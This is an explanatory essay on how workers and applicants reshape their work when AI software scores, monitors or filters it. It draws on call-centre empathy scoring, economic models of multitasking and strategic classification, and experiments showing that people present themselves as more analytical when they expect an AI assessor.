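# How people reshape their work when AI systems grade, monitor or filter it

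## What it means for work to be readable by a machine

An AI evaluator is software that grades, monitors, ranks or filters work. Employers use it to monitor phone calls and shifts, testing companies to grade essays, software projects to review proposed code, and social media companies to rank or filter posts. People who know that software is judging them often change what they do. Some of these changes improve the work, while others only raise the score. A change that raises the score can also make the work worse in ways the software does not detect.

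Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises the public on wills, probate and estates, uses AI to review every conversation between its staff and clients, as Rose (2026) reported in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*. Rose relays a whistleblower's account, from The Guardian, that the system comes from OpenAI, assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores. The whistleblower called it "oppressive and dystopian". The firm rejects that description and says the reviews help it coach staff and keep standards consistent.

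In such a workplace, the software grades a support agent when it scores a finished call, and monitors the agent when it records everything they say, whether or not anyone looks at the record. If low scores determine which calls a supervisor listens to, the software is also doing triage. An agent being graded wants a high score, while an agent under triage only needs scores high enough to keep their calls from reaching the supervisor.

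Call centres in Britain commonly use software to monitor how their workers speak. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers. Of the agents in telecoms and finance, 81.3 percent worked under constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, which classes speech as positive or negative. Software can check every call, whereas supervisors used to listen to a sample.

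### The score and the thing it stands for

Genesys, in *Understand agent empathy analysis*, a help page for buyers of its call-centre software, sets out the arithmetic of one such score. The program sorts each phrase the agent utters into empathetic, neutral or unhelpful. With E empathetic phrases and U unhelpful ones, the score is

100 × (E − U) / (E + U)

which runs from −100 to +100. Two empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones give −20. Neutral phrases drop out altogether.

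An evaluation's construct is the quality it is meant to measure, here the agent's empathy. A proxy is the measurable feature that stands in for it, here the balance of phrases. The score can easily fail to reflect the agent's empathy. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes patiently talking a caller through a repair, in language the program classes as neutral, and says "I appreciate your patience" once. That agent scores 100. An agent who fixes nothing and signs off with "Sorry that we couldn't help you", which Genesys lists among its empathetic examples, also scores 100. "There is nothing we can do" is on the unhelpful list, so it lowers the score even when it is true and the caller needs to hear it.

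Practitioners have run into the same gap. A manager writing in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) describes calls that looked flawless in AI sentiment analysis, including one in which the agent calmly warned a member that the agent would hang up if put on hold. Josh Dzieza reported the opposite error in a 2020 article for The Verge, republished by Basic Income Today as *The robots are here, they're working in management*. Managers had praised an insurance agent whom Dzieza calls Angela for her empathetic manner, but software from a company called Voci kept marking her down for negative emotion, and nobody could tell her exactly why. Voci's spokesperson conceded that judgements of emotion are subjective but said that the training data should, in the aggregate, control for tone and accent. These anecdotes establish that the gap exists but don't show how often scores are wrong.

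### Kinds of evaluator

The older type of AI evaluator is a feature-based scorer. Its designers pick the features in advance, such as the seconds of silence in a call, the length of the call and the number of times the agent says "sorry". The program measures each feature, weights it and adds up the results. Anyone who learns the list of features can in principle work out what would raise the score.

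Developers train a large language model (LLM) on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further to follow instructions, without writing it a list of features. When a call centre has an LLM mark a call from its transcript against a set of criteria, or pick the better of two calls, the model is called an LLM judge. A system that returns pass or fail on 50 aspects of a conversation is probably an LLM judge. While a feature counter uses only a few numbers, an LLM judge processes the whole transcript, but even the people who deploy it may be unable to say which parts of the transcript affected the verdict.

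Developers use reward models to train other AI systems. To build one, they typically show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a model to predict that approval as a number. They then train a second model to produce answers that score higher. The "worker" here is software, and training moves it toward what the evaluator rewards, so it doesn't need to guess what that is.

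### Legibility

The legibility of a piece of work is how easily an evaluator can parse and assess it. The political scientist James Scott made the term prominent in *Seeing Like a State* (1998, reissued 2020), a book about governments.

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much saleable wood, and so how much revenue, the state's forests would yield. This was hard to estimate in old-growth forest. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail of the matching colour, then subtracted the leftover nails from the number they had started with to get the count. Mathematicians worked out the volume of wood in a standard tree of each size. Officials could then use tables built on these figures to estimate the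 timber in a whole forest without leaving the office. The tables left out the fodder, thatch, medicines and kindling that villagers took from the same trees.

After measuring the forest, the foresters changed it to fit their measurements. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Villagers lost their grazing and much else. As a source of timber, though, the new forest did very well at first. It reversed a decline in the wood supply, and the success lasted a long time because a single crop might take eighty years to mature. But in later generations of spruce, according to an account that Scott quotes, production fell by 20 to 30 percent. Scott traces most of the damage to the simplification itself, which had removed things that the timber depended on but the tables left out. Without litter and dead wood the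 soil grew thinner, and stands of identical trees were vulnerable to storms and pests.

Scott offers the forest as a parable, and it is not evidence about call centres. Foresters imposed the change on the trees. Managers may likewise reshape support agents' work through scripts and procedures, which the computer scientist Philip Agre's idea of "capture" covers. But agents, unlike trees, can guess what an official is looking for, so they may also reshape the work themselves.

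Legibility also depends on the reader. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), compares local names for people and places with official ones. Local names are precise and efficient for those who know the area. States design theirs for an official "stranger" who has to identify people across many localities. The same difference arises when software monitors a phone call. If an agent pauses after a widow mentions her husband, the widow may well hear sympathy, but a program that measures silence records a gap.

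### What happens to a measure under pressure

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social programmes in the same decade, argued that the more decisions depend on an indicator, the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. In a call centre where nobody scores empathy, for example, the agents who say "sorry" may well be the more considerate ones. Once bonuses depend on how often agents apologise, inconsiderate agents say it too, and managers learn less from the count, as Goodhart's law predicts. Calls also fill up with apologies that callers did not need, which is the distortion Campbell described. Both laws are generalisations from experience, and neither specifies how large the effect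 is or when it fails to appear.

Reactivity is the wider term for any change in behaviour that comes from knowing or believing that one is being evaluated. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea for public measures in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), whose abstract appears in ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?* They name two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, people act on a measure as if it were true and so help to make it true, as when a manager gives low scorers the worst shifts and their work then declines. Commensuration turns unlike qualities into amounts on one scale. For example, patience and speed both become points, so an agent can trade one for the other. Elsewhere, Espeland separates strategic reverse engineering, in which people work backwards from a measure to the actions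 that would raise it, from emotional attachment to the number, which involves no strategy.

### Four responses to an evaluator

Reactivity includes both good and bad changes. We can tell them apart by imagining that the support agent learns that a score like Genesys' now counts towards her bonus.

She may get better at the job. An agent who used to tell callers "I don't know what to tell you", another phrase on the unhelpful list, might start finding out the answer. Her score would then rise because her calls had improved. Employers and vendors say the scores are meant for this kind of coaching, and the way the scores are calculated doesn't rule out such improvement.

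Restructuring means reorganising a task so that the evaluator can parse it, whether or not the work improves. The agent might express her concern in a full sentence when a sympathetic murmur would have been enough. She might also stop bringing a colleague onto difficult calls, because Genesys's calculation excludes any stretch in which two agents deal with the customer together. Employers can impose something close to this. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece for *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*. Rhys, an adviser at the British telecoms company BT, already knew nearly all the processes but still had to follow the scripts and system procedures, which made the calls longer.

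Gaming a score raises it without improving the quality it stands for. One worker told Dzieza that saying "sorry" a lot was enough to meet the empathy metric. Under the Genesys formula, if the program counted every apology, adding eight to the call that scored −20 would raise its score to 100 × (10 − 3) / (10 + 3), or about +54. The agent would still have corrected none of the three lapses. People can game activity trackers too. A worker told Dencik and colleagues that people at the Greek offices of the call-centre company Teleperformance left heavy objects on their keyboards or came back every few minutes to move the mouse.

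Evasion makes work harder for the machine to read while keeping it readable to people. Amy, another BT interviewee, said most of her colleagues turn their computer cameras away, though anyone at the next desk can still see them. An agent giving a caller bad news could replace "there is nothing we can do" with a roundabout phrase that the caller understands but the program classes as neutral.

None of these definitions depends on motive. An agent who apologizes in the mistaken belief that callers enjoy it is gaming in this sense, just as a cynical agent is. Researchers can seldom observe motives, but they can check whether quality rose, provided that someone measures it separately from the score.

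Some behaviour still falls between two categories. Suppose the employer requires every agent to say "I can completely understand why you're so upset" near the start of each call. A caller who has just lost a parent may find the sentence a comfort, and an abrupt agent who would never otherwise have said it has improved. Another caller only wants to know which form to send. The sentence delays that caller, and the agent who says it is earning points by gaming. Required sympathy can also be badly wrong for the call. Dzieza describes an agent who was filling in forms and half listening while a program called Cogito kept prompting her to show empathy. She kept saying "I'm sorry" to a caller who was laughing over the birth of a child.

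Whether the required phrase is an improvement or gaming therefore depends on the mix of callers. The score rises either way, so a better test would be whether callers feel better treated, or whether they call back with the same problem.

### The argument that unread quality falls

The main worry about AI evaluators combines these ideas into an argument with four premises:

1. The evaluator reads only part of what makes the work good.
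2. People know or guess which part.
3. They have something at stake and room to adjust.
4. Effort on the readable part comes at the expense of the rest.

Therefore the quality that the evaluator does not read ends up lower than it would have been without the evaluator.

The first premise is hard to dispute when the grader is a phrase counter. An LLM judge with 50 criteria assesses much more, but it still uses only the call, and a client may not find out for months whether the advice on probate was right.

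The second premise can hold even if nobody publishes the criteria. Pannini and Benassi found workers whose scores had dropped without explanation. Managers and software suppliers typically assured them that only the technical content of a call counted, but many of the union representatives interviewed across eight call centres suspected that tone and accent mattered too. Many managers seemed to have little idea how the scoring worked. Angela's best guess was that the software classified her fast, loud speech and her silences as negative emotion. The silences came from trying to meet a different target, for keeping callers off hold. A guess like hers is a lay belief, a common-sense assumption about what an AI evaluator rewards, and it may be mistaken. A worker with a mistaken belief can stop doing something callers value in order to do something the software doesn't score.

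Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related metrics can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 percent. Agents can adjust to some metrics more easily than others. Anyone can add an apology to a call, but Nick, at BT, could not cut off a customer whose call ran into a scheduled break, and was still marked down for not keeping to the timetable.

The fourth premise is the least secure. An apology takes two seconds and seems to displace little. Finding out the answer to a caller's question both helps the caller and improves the score. But speed targets can get in the way of helping callers. Grace, also at BT, described hurrying calls along "instead of doing what you need to do for the customer". Economists have formally modelled how people divide effort between measured and unmeasured tasks. How well the premise holds depends largely on which of these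 situations is typical.

Quality can also fall without anybody adapting. Grace remembered an older adviser who tended to listen to the customer before starting the work. That made him slow, but he never changed how he worked, and the call centre lost a careful listener when the company eventually managed him out.

Dencik and colleagues themselves consider the software less important. One of their interviewees in Greece said "you are meant to please the system", but most traced their troubles to managers, company culture and the business model, and the same statistics could be oppressive under one supervisor and almost harmless under another. The interviews date from 2022 and early 2023, and many of the BT workers belonged to a union, so they are a poor guide to how common any of this is. But they suggest that the same evaluator might reshape the work in one office and leave it nearly unchanged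 in another. Pannini and Benassi noticed that agents felt less negative about the software in workplaces where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

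## Why effort moves toward the part of the work that is scored

Economists have a standard model of the fourth premise, that effort on the readable part of a job comes at the expense of the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates it with a dispute over teachers' pay in which both sides' predictions could come true. Supporters of bonuses for test results expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill whatever the tests covered and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills.

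### Two kinds of effort

A small version of the model is enough to see why. On each call, a support agent chooses an amount of readable effort, e1, which the software scores, and an amount of unreadable effort, e2, such as double-checking that her advice is right. A unit of readable effort brings her w1 and a unit of unreadable effort brings her w2. Her employer can't pay for what nobody measures, so w2 stands for what she gets out of careful work anyway, such as a caller's thanks or her own satisfaction. The effort costs her

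½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The squared terms make each further unit more tiring than the last. The number k sets how much one kind of effort adds to the cost of the other. It is positive if the two compete, for instance for the same minutes, and zero if they are independent. The agent adds effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which gives w1 = e1 + k·e2 and w2 = e2 + k·e1. Solving the pair gives

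e1 = (w1 − k·w2) / (1 − k²)
e2 = (w2 − k·w1) / (1 − k²)

as long as neither comes out negative. Now suppose the employer doubles w1 from 1 to 2 while w2 stays at 1.

| k | Effort when w1 = 1 | Effort when w1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (efforts compete) | e1 = 0.67, e2 = 0.67 | e1 = 2, e2 = 0 |
| 0 (independent) | e1 = 1, e2 = 1 | e1 = 2, e2 = 1 |
| −0.5 (efforts help each other) | e1 = 2, e2 = 2 | e1 = 3.33, e2 = 2.67 |

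In the first row, the agent stops checking her advice altogether because an hour spent on it now costs her more in lost bonus, although she values careful work as much as before. In the second row, the unread work does not change, and in the third it improves.

Total effort in the first row rises from 1.33 to 2. If the two kinds of effort add up, the employer has gained. But some work needs both. A courteous call that ends in wrong advice on probate may be worth nothing to the client. If we measure the value of a call by e1 × e2, that value falls from 0.44 to zero even though the agent's readable effort triples.

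Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the bonus an employer should offer. If we ignore the worker's dislike of risky pay, their formula reduces here to w1 = B1 − k·B2, where B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of one more unit of readable and unreadable effort, respectively. With k at 0.5, and unreadable effort worth twice as much as readable effort, the best bonus is zero. A more accurate score would not help, because it would still leave out the unreadable effort.

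They use a stricter case to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable. The builder's courtesy, attention to detail and advice are hard to measure. Suppose a job done with none of them is worthless, and the builder can switch time freely between them and speed. Then any bonus for speed, however small, will lead the builder to spend all his or her time on speed. A fixed price is better because a builder who doesn't mind a certain amount of work will divide it however the owner asks.

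Employers can also sort tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure and attach strong incentives only to the measurable jobs, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. A call centre might score the agents who reset passwords but not those who answer the bereavement line. But in the model in *Bonus Culture* (Benabou and Tirole, 2016), firms competing for talented staff bid up performance pay, which shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation.

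### A test in five factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, nearly reproduced the model's conditions with workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks in five factories in Fujian, China. Managers inspected quality only lightly and did not identify who had made a faulty unit. The researchers offered a quantity bonus worth about 40 percent of base pay and hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it. Across 126 workers, output rose by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent.

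Nearly all of this came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29 percent and whose defect rate rose by 97 percent. Workers who already earned piece rates produced only 3.7 percent more, with no statistically significant rise in defects. The researchers attribute this to piece-rate workers already producing close to their limit, so the bonus could not raise their output much. Hong and colleagues reported the same split in the version they published in 2018. By this reasoning, tying pay to a new AI score should distort work more in a salaried job than in one that has paid by the call for years.

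Earlier studies had mostly found weak trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues suspect this is because somebody could usually see the unrewarded work. They cite an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which the Journal of Public Economics paid its referees to meet a deadline. The referees got faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, stayed as good as before. But their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. If this explanation is right, scoring software is more dangerous when it replaces a supervisor who listened to calls than when it is used alongside one.

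### Moving the pass mark

Many evaluators give a verdict, such as whether a call passes or a post stays up, instead of paying by the point. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models such verdicts as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant knows the rule and can change what Jury sees, but does so only if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change, which both players know. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything. As an example, the paper cites a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school selected children on that basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

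Suppose that everyone whose honest test score is above 60 is qualified and nobody else is. Passing is worth 10 units of effort to each person, and each extra point takes 1 unit. With the pass mark at 60, someone who would honestly score 52 needs 8 units to pass, so they make the effort. Someone at 45 would need 15 and doesn't bother. Everyone above 50 can therefore pass, qualified or not. A designer who foresees this moves the mark to 70. Now only people above 60 find passing worth the effort, and the results are correct again.

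This correction burdens qualified people. A woman with an honest score of 62, who would have passed under the old mark without extra effort, must now gain 8 points that have nothing to do with her ability. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) defined the "social burden" as the average cost qualified people must bear to be accepted. If qualified people's scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, a quarter of them must raise their scores, by 5 points on average, so the burden is 1.25 points per qualified person. A mark of 65 would cut it to about 0.3, but would also let in the unqualified people between 55 and 60. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution can't become more accurate than it would be under the naive mark without raising this burden. They point to creditworthy Americans who still open lines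 of credit to raise their scores.

Some people also need more effort than others to gain a point. If the woman at 62 needs 2 units of effort per point, because she has no time or money for coaching, reaching 70 would take 16 units and she gives up. An unqualified man at 55 who needs only 0.5 units per point reaches 70 with 7.5. Milli and colleagues found that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. Angela, the insurance agent whose fast, loud speech may have lowered her emotion score, could be in a similar position, since she would have to change how she talks to earn a score that other agents get by talking normally.

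### Rules that reward real improvement

Nothing Contestant does in this game makes Contestant more deserving, so every response to the rule is gaming. Real test takers can also study, so *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) allows for several ways of raising a score, some of which the evaluator wants to encourage.

In their classroom example, a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. In a simplified version, an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 3 points and an hour of studying by 2. If the two count equally, an hour of studying still raises the grade by 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5.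 Studying is the best choice whenever the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade. By choosing weights in that range, the teacher makes cheating a worse use of time than studying, even with no way to detect it.

This works because studying raises both marks. To match an hour of studying, the student would need 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would match it, 48 minutes in total, and no choice of weights could make the student study. A more complex formula would fail too, as long as it never penalised better marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a linear rule, a plain weighted sum of the marks, can induce any pattern of effort that such a formula can.

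Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem gives some reason to doubt that a more sophisticated evaluator will stop gaming if it uses the same features as a simple one. A better approach is to add a feature that good work improves and the existing tricks don't. In their example, a review site ranks restaurants by both ratings and visits. An owner who wants to cheat then has to buy fake visits as well as fake reviews, while better food raises both ratings and visits. A call centre could likewise combine its empathy score with the share of callers who ring back about the same problem, which an agent can't lower by saying "sorry".

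In Kleinberg and Raghavan's formal model, though, the evaluator decides which efforts count as improvement and which as gaming, so an employer who wants short calls could count hurrying as improvement. Some responses are neither cheating nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child-welfare tool that treats a family's use of food stamps or public housing as a sign of risk. Families might avoid help they need to keep their scores down.

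Later work combines this distinction with pass marks. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), people aim for a reasonable chance of passing, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's students always want a higher score. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) compares pass/fail rules on several datasets. The rule designed to account for real improvement made the fewest errors, although people's responses were simulated with a model.

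### Where the assumptions can fail

These models usually assume that people know the rule fully and respond to it perfectly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether people who know the rule respond perfectly. They asked 100 people how a relative should divide ten hours of preparation for a college application, and showed them a chart of the true weights that an AI system would use. When two parts of the application counted equally, 21 of 27 participants found a best division, but only one of 24 did when four parts counted unequally. The interview should have received eight of the ten hours, but participants gave it about four on average. They gave nearly two to the LinkedIn profile, which should have received none.

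Participants were advising an imaginary relative and might have taken more care over their own bonuses, but the result is still strong evidence against the strict assumption. Software trained against a reward model probably fits that assumption better, because training keeps pushing the software toward whatever scores well. The argument about unread quality needs only the looser assumption that people shift their effort roughly toward what is scored. An employer could test this by telling only some agents the criteria. If those agents worked no differently from the others, the looser assumption would be wrong. Confusion about the criteria doesn't reliably protect the evaluator either. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that a firm can do worse when people misjudge the weights, because qualified people may stop before they reach the required score.

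To adapt to a rule, people also have to know about it before they act. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) excludes past criminal records and medical diagnoses from its model for this reason. An employer could likewise run new scoring software on last year's call recordings, which would show how agents spoke before they had adapted to it. Keeping the criteria secret is a less dependable safeguard, since people can often work them out from the software's decisions.

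The assumption that scored and unscored work compete for effort would be wrong for any workplace where a bonus raised the scored work and secret checks found the unscored work as good as before. There is some evidence of this. The studies that Hong and colleagues review include experiments in Kenya and India that paid teachers for their students' results and found no harm to outcomes that earned no bonus. Al-Ubaydli and co-authors even found better work under piece rates than under a flat wage. So k differs from job to job and has to be measured for each one.

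The remaining assumption is self-interest, and the usual objection is that professional norms lead people to keep making unrewarded effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom partly agree, since they assume that teachers do some unmeasured teaching without extra pay and that workers enjoy their work up to a point. In the small model above, such a norm raises w2. If the agent's own regard for careful advice rises from 1 to 1.5, her unreadable effort returns to 0.67, its level before the bonus, even with w1 at 2. But it would fall again if the employer raised w1 further. A norm that sets a fixed minimum, such as never giving advice without checking it, would protect that effort better.

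Medicine offers some evidence that such norms matter. *Professional norms and physician behavior* (Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter, 2015) describes a controlled experiment in which norms from the Hippocratic tradition led prospective physicians to give more weight to the patient's benefit and less to their own profit. *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) found that when Pennsylvania introduced report cards on heart surgeons, the surgeons' response to what they learned about their own performance was four times as large as their response to profit incentives.

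Kolstad's result is also a warning because the surgeons were responding to a published measure. People who take pride in their work can come to take pride in their score, and if the score leaves out part of the job, they may put less effort into that part, just as they would for money. Self-interest alone would poorly explain workers giving up a bonus to protect unscored care when the two clearly competed. The older adviser whom BT managed out looks like such a case, though callers benefited from his norm only while he kept his job.

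## Reactivity: how people change when they know a machine is judging

Job applicants seldom know the scoring rule, unlike the people in most of these models. They may learn that software will read their application, in some places because the law requires employers to tell them, but they have to guess what it scores highly. The second premise, that people know or guess which part of the work the evaluator reads, often rests on lay beliefs like these. People who post on social media hold similar beliefs about what moderation software catches.

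Many people believe that AI rewards logic and facts and gives little credit for feeling or intuition. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, on whether people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them.

### Describing oneself to an AI

For a pilot study, the researchers posted two openings for an event planner on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. One said an AI would assess applications and the other said a human would, but they were otherwise identical. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across 278 applications, the average rating was 4.41 among those told to expect an AI and 4.02 among those told to expect a human. The difference was small (d = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant.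 Because of Upwork's limits, the researchers could not assign freelancers strictly at random. They also told applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which probably encouraged them to adjust their answers.

A controlled experiment by Goergen and colleagues found a larger effect. They asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college and told them, at random, that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those facing the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.44) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The gap was much wider when participants rated how far their assessor would prioritize analytical qualities over intuitive ones (5.79 for the AI against 4.19 for the human, d = 1.23).

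In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to represent the US population, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations and didn't vary significantly with participants' AI literacy, attitudes to AI or frequency of use. It was stronger among younger people, but the researchers tested so many traits that one such result could be due to chance.

People also adjust to human assessors. In another study, a third group described how they approach tasks without being told about any assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, while people facing a human assessor averaged 5.60 (0.18 points higher) and people facing an AI averaged 5.85 (0.43 points higher). Goergen and colleagues treat the third group's answers as an approximation of the truth. Those answers may be inaccurate, since people may flatter themselves in any survey, but with random assignment the three averages should have matched if the assessor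 made no difference.

In the same study, people facing an AI assessor rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, and ethical and social considerations, as we would expect if they were playing down qualities they thought software would ignore. They also said they put in less effort, which is harder to explain as an attempt to impress anyone.

### Who would get the job

In the same study, about 390 participants described themselves twice, at least four days apart, once for an AI assessor and once for a human one. Their analytical ratings averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. Goergen and colleagues then considered a hypothetical employer who hires everyone scoring above 6. They found that 27 percent of participants would get the job if they had answered for an AI but not if they had answered for a human.

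The 27 percent comes from a cut-off that the researchers chose and applied to two sets of self-ratings, not from any selection by an AI. The cut-off of 6 is exactly the average answer under AI assessment, so a small shift was probably enough to carry many people over it, though Goergen and colleagues say that other cut-offs produced similar patterns. The figure also counts only people who passed with the AI assessor but not with the human one. People rarely fill in a questionnaire the same way twice, so some participants would presumably have passed only with the human assessor, and subtracting them would give a smaller net effect.

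The figure also compares two processes, whereas a real employer usually puts all its applicants through one. If every applicant's score rose by the same half point, raising the pass mark by half a point would select the same people. The shift changes who is selected only when some applicants shift more than others.

### A ranking with something at stake

On a 7-point scale, people can rate themselves as both highly analytical and highly intuitive, without consequence. Goergen and colleagues therefore designed a task that forced 1,789 online workers to choose. Each worker ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well the attributes described them. The researchers told the workers, truthfully, that the ranking would determine whether they got into a pool of research participants, and that either a "qualified algorithm" or a "qualified person" would judge it.

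Adding the positions of the four analytical attributes gives a score between 10, if they take the top four places, and 26, if they take the bottom four. At 18, neither kind of attribute ranks higher overall. The median was 18 for workers facing a person and 16 for those facing an algorithm, a difference small enough to come from moving one analytical attribute up two places.

The researchers report an effect of r = 0.11, where 0 would mean that the assessor made no difference to the rankings. About 1 percent of the variation between people (r squared) is associated with the kind of assessor. If we picked one worker at random from each group, the one facing the algorithm would have the more analytical ranking about 56 times in 100, counting ties as half, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

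An effect this small is very little help in judging any one applicant, but it can still change how many people clear a strict pass mark. If scores followed a bell curve and 10 percent of people passed when writing for a person, about 14 percent would pass the same mark when writing for an algorithm.

Goergen and colleagues call the ranking a measure of behaviour, and it did have consequences, but it is still a self-description. Nobody in the study had to solve a problem, so we can't tell from it whether people who claim to be more analytical for an AI also work more analytically for one. The researchers also surveyed 1,421 real job applicants who had taken a game-based assessment from the recruitment software company Equalture. The company had not said who or what would judge them. Applicants who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was judging them tended to report adjusting their behaviour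 more (r = 0.12). This finding concerns behaviour during a task, but it relies on the applicants' own reports, and suspicious people may adjust more in any assessment.

### Changing the belief

If the belief about AI causes the shift, weakening the belief should make the shift smaller. Goergen and colleagues tested this with the same ranking task and 2,321 new participants. Before ranking their attributes, one group facing the algorithm had to write down why their expectations about its strengths might be wrong. That group's median score was 20, the same as for people facing a human, while the median for the others facing the algorithm was 18.

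A second experiment, with 2,370 participants, used a stronger intervention. Researchers told one group that it was "a misjudgment" to think algorithms can't process emotions and intuition, and asked them for a reason the algorithm might focus on these. This reversed the effect, with a median of 21 in that group, compared with 20 for people facing a human and 19 for people facing the algorithm without the message.

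In both experiments, many more people dropped out of the group with the writing task. In the first, 196 people left that group, more than a fifth of it, compared with 27 and 28 from the other two. In the second, the numbers were 144, 31 and 34. People willing to write a paragraph about an algorithm's possible strengths might have ranked intuitive attributes higher anyway. The second message also nearly told participants what to emphasise. Even so, the reversal is good evidence that people adjust how they describe themselves to whatever clue they have about the assessor.

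Many employers say that AI screens candidates but a human makes the final decision. In another experiment by Goergen and colleagues, with 2,330 participants, this process reduced the shift but did not remove it. The median score was 19 among participants told about such a process, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

Applicants who play down their soft skills because they believe AI overlooks them may be hurting themselves. Genesys's call-centre software, for example, scores empathy. In hiring, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a field experiment suggesting that AI assessment picks up soft skills that human recruiters overlook. An applicant who hides her warmth from such a system may lower her score by suppressing a quality that the system measures and the employer wants. The argument about unread quality doesn't cover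 this case, because it depends on people being roughly right about what the system measures.

### Writing captions for ChatGPT

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people's work changes along with their self-descriptions. They paid 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, randomly telling 105 of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a human would. Both groups knew that captions would be graded on being interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture among those with the same kind of grader, so expecting a lenient grader gave nobody a reason to slack off.

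People writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than the other group (251 characters on average, against 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, against 94). They pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, compared with 10.4 percent in the other group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, such as a chatbot. A few people did much of the pasting, and 26 of the 208 did it in at least 18 of the 20 rounds. Ten extra people pasting in every round would produce about the whole difference in pasting between the groups.

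The researchers then had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption, regardless of which grader the writer had expected. They conclude that expecting ChatGPT to grade a caption lowers its quality when length is held fixed. That conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment for length. They estimate that 100 extra characters add about 1 point to a human grade and 0.5 to a ChatGPT grade, on a scale from 0 to 9.

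| Who graded | Written for a human | Written for ChatGPT | Raw gap | Value of 22 extra characters | Gap at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 | +0.10 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 | −0.27 | 0.11 | −0.38 |

Human graders scored the captions written for ChatGPT slightly higher before the adjustment but lower after it. In their own regressions, which include additional controls, Almog and colleagues found that these captions scored 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation lower across human and AI grades.

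Comparing captions of the same length can mislead because the choice of grader changed how much people wrote. Suppose careful writers produce 240 characters for a human and 260 for ChatGPT, while hasty writers produce 220 and 240. If we compare only 240-character captions, we compare careful people who wrote for a human with hasty people who wrote for ChatGPT. The second group will look worse even if expecting ChatGPT to grade them made nobody write worse. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but holding length fixed can make them differ again.

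The raw grades avoid this problem, but the graders disagreed. ChatGPT gave lower grades to captions written for it. The graduate students gave those captions slightly higher grades, mainly because they liked the pasted ones. When the researchers looked at pasted and typed captions separately, the students' grades did not differ significantly between the groups. I would not make much of the students' 0.10-point gap, because the significance test appears to treat all 4,160 captions as independent, although each person wrote 20 of them.

 

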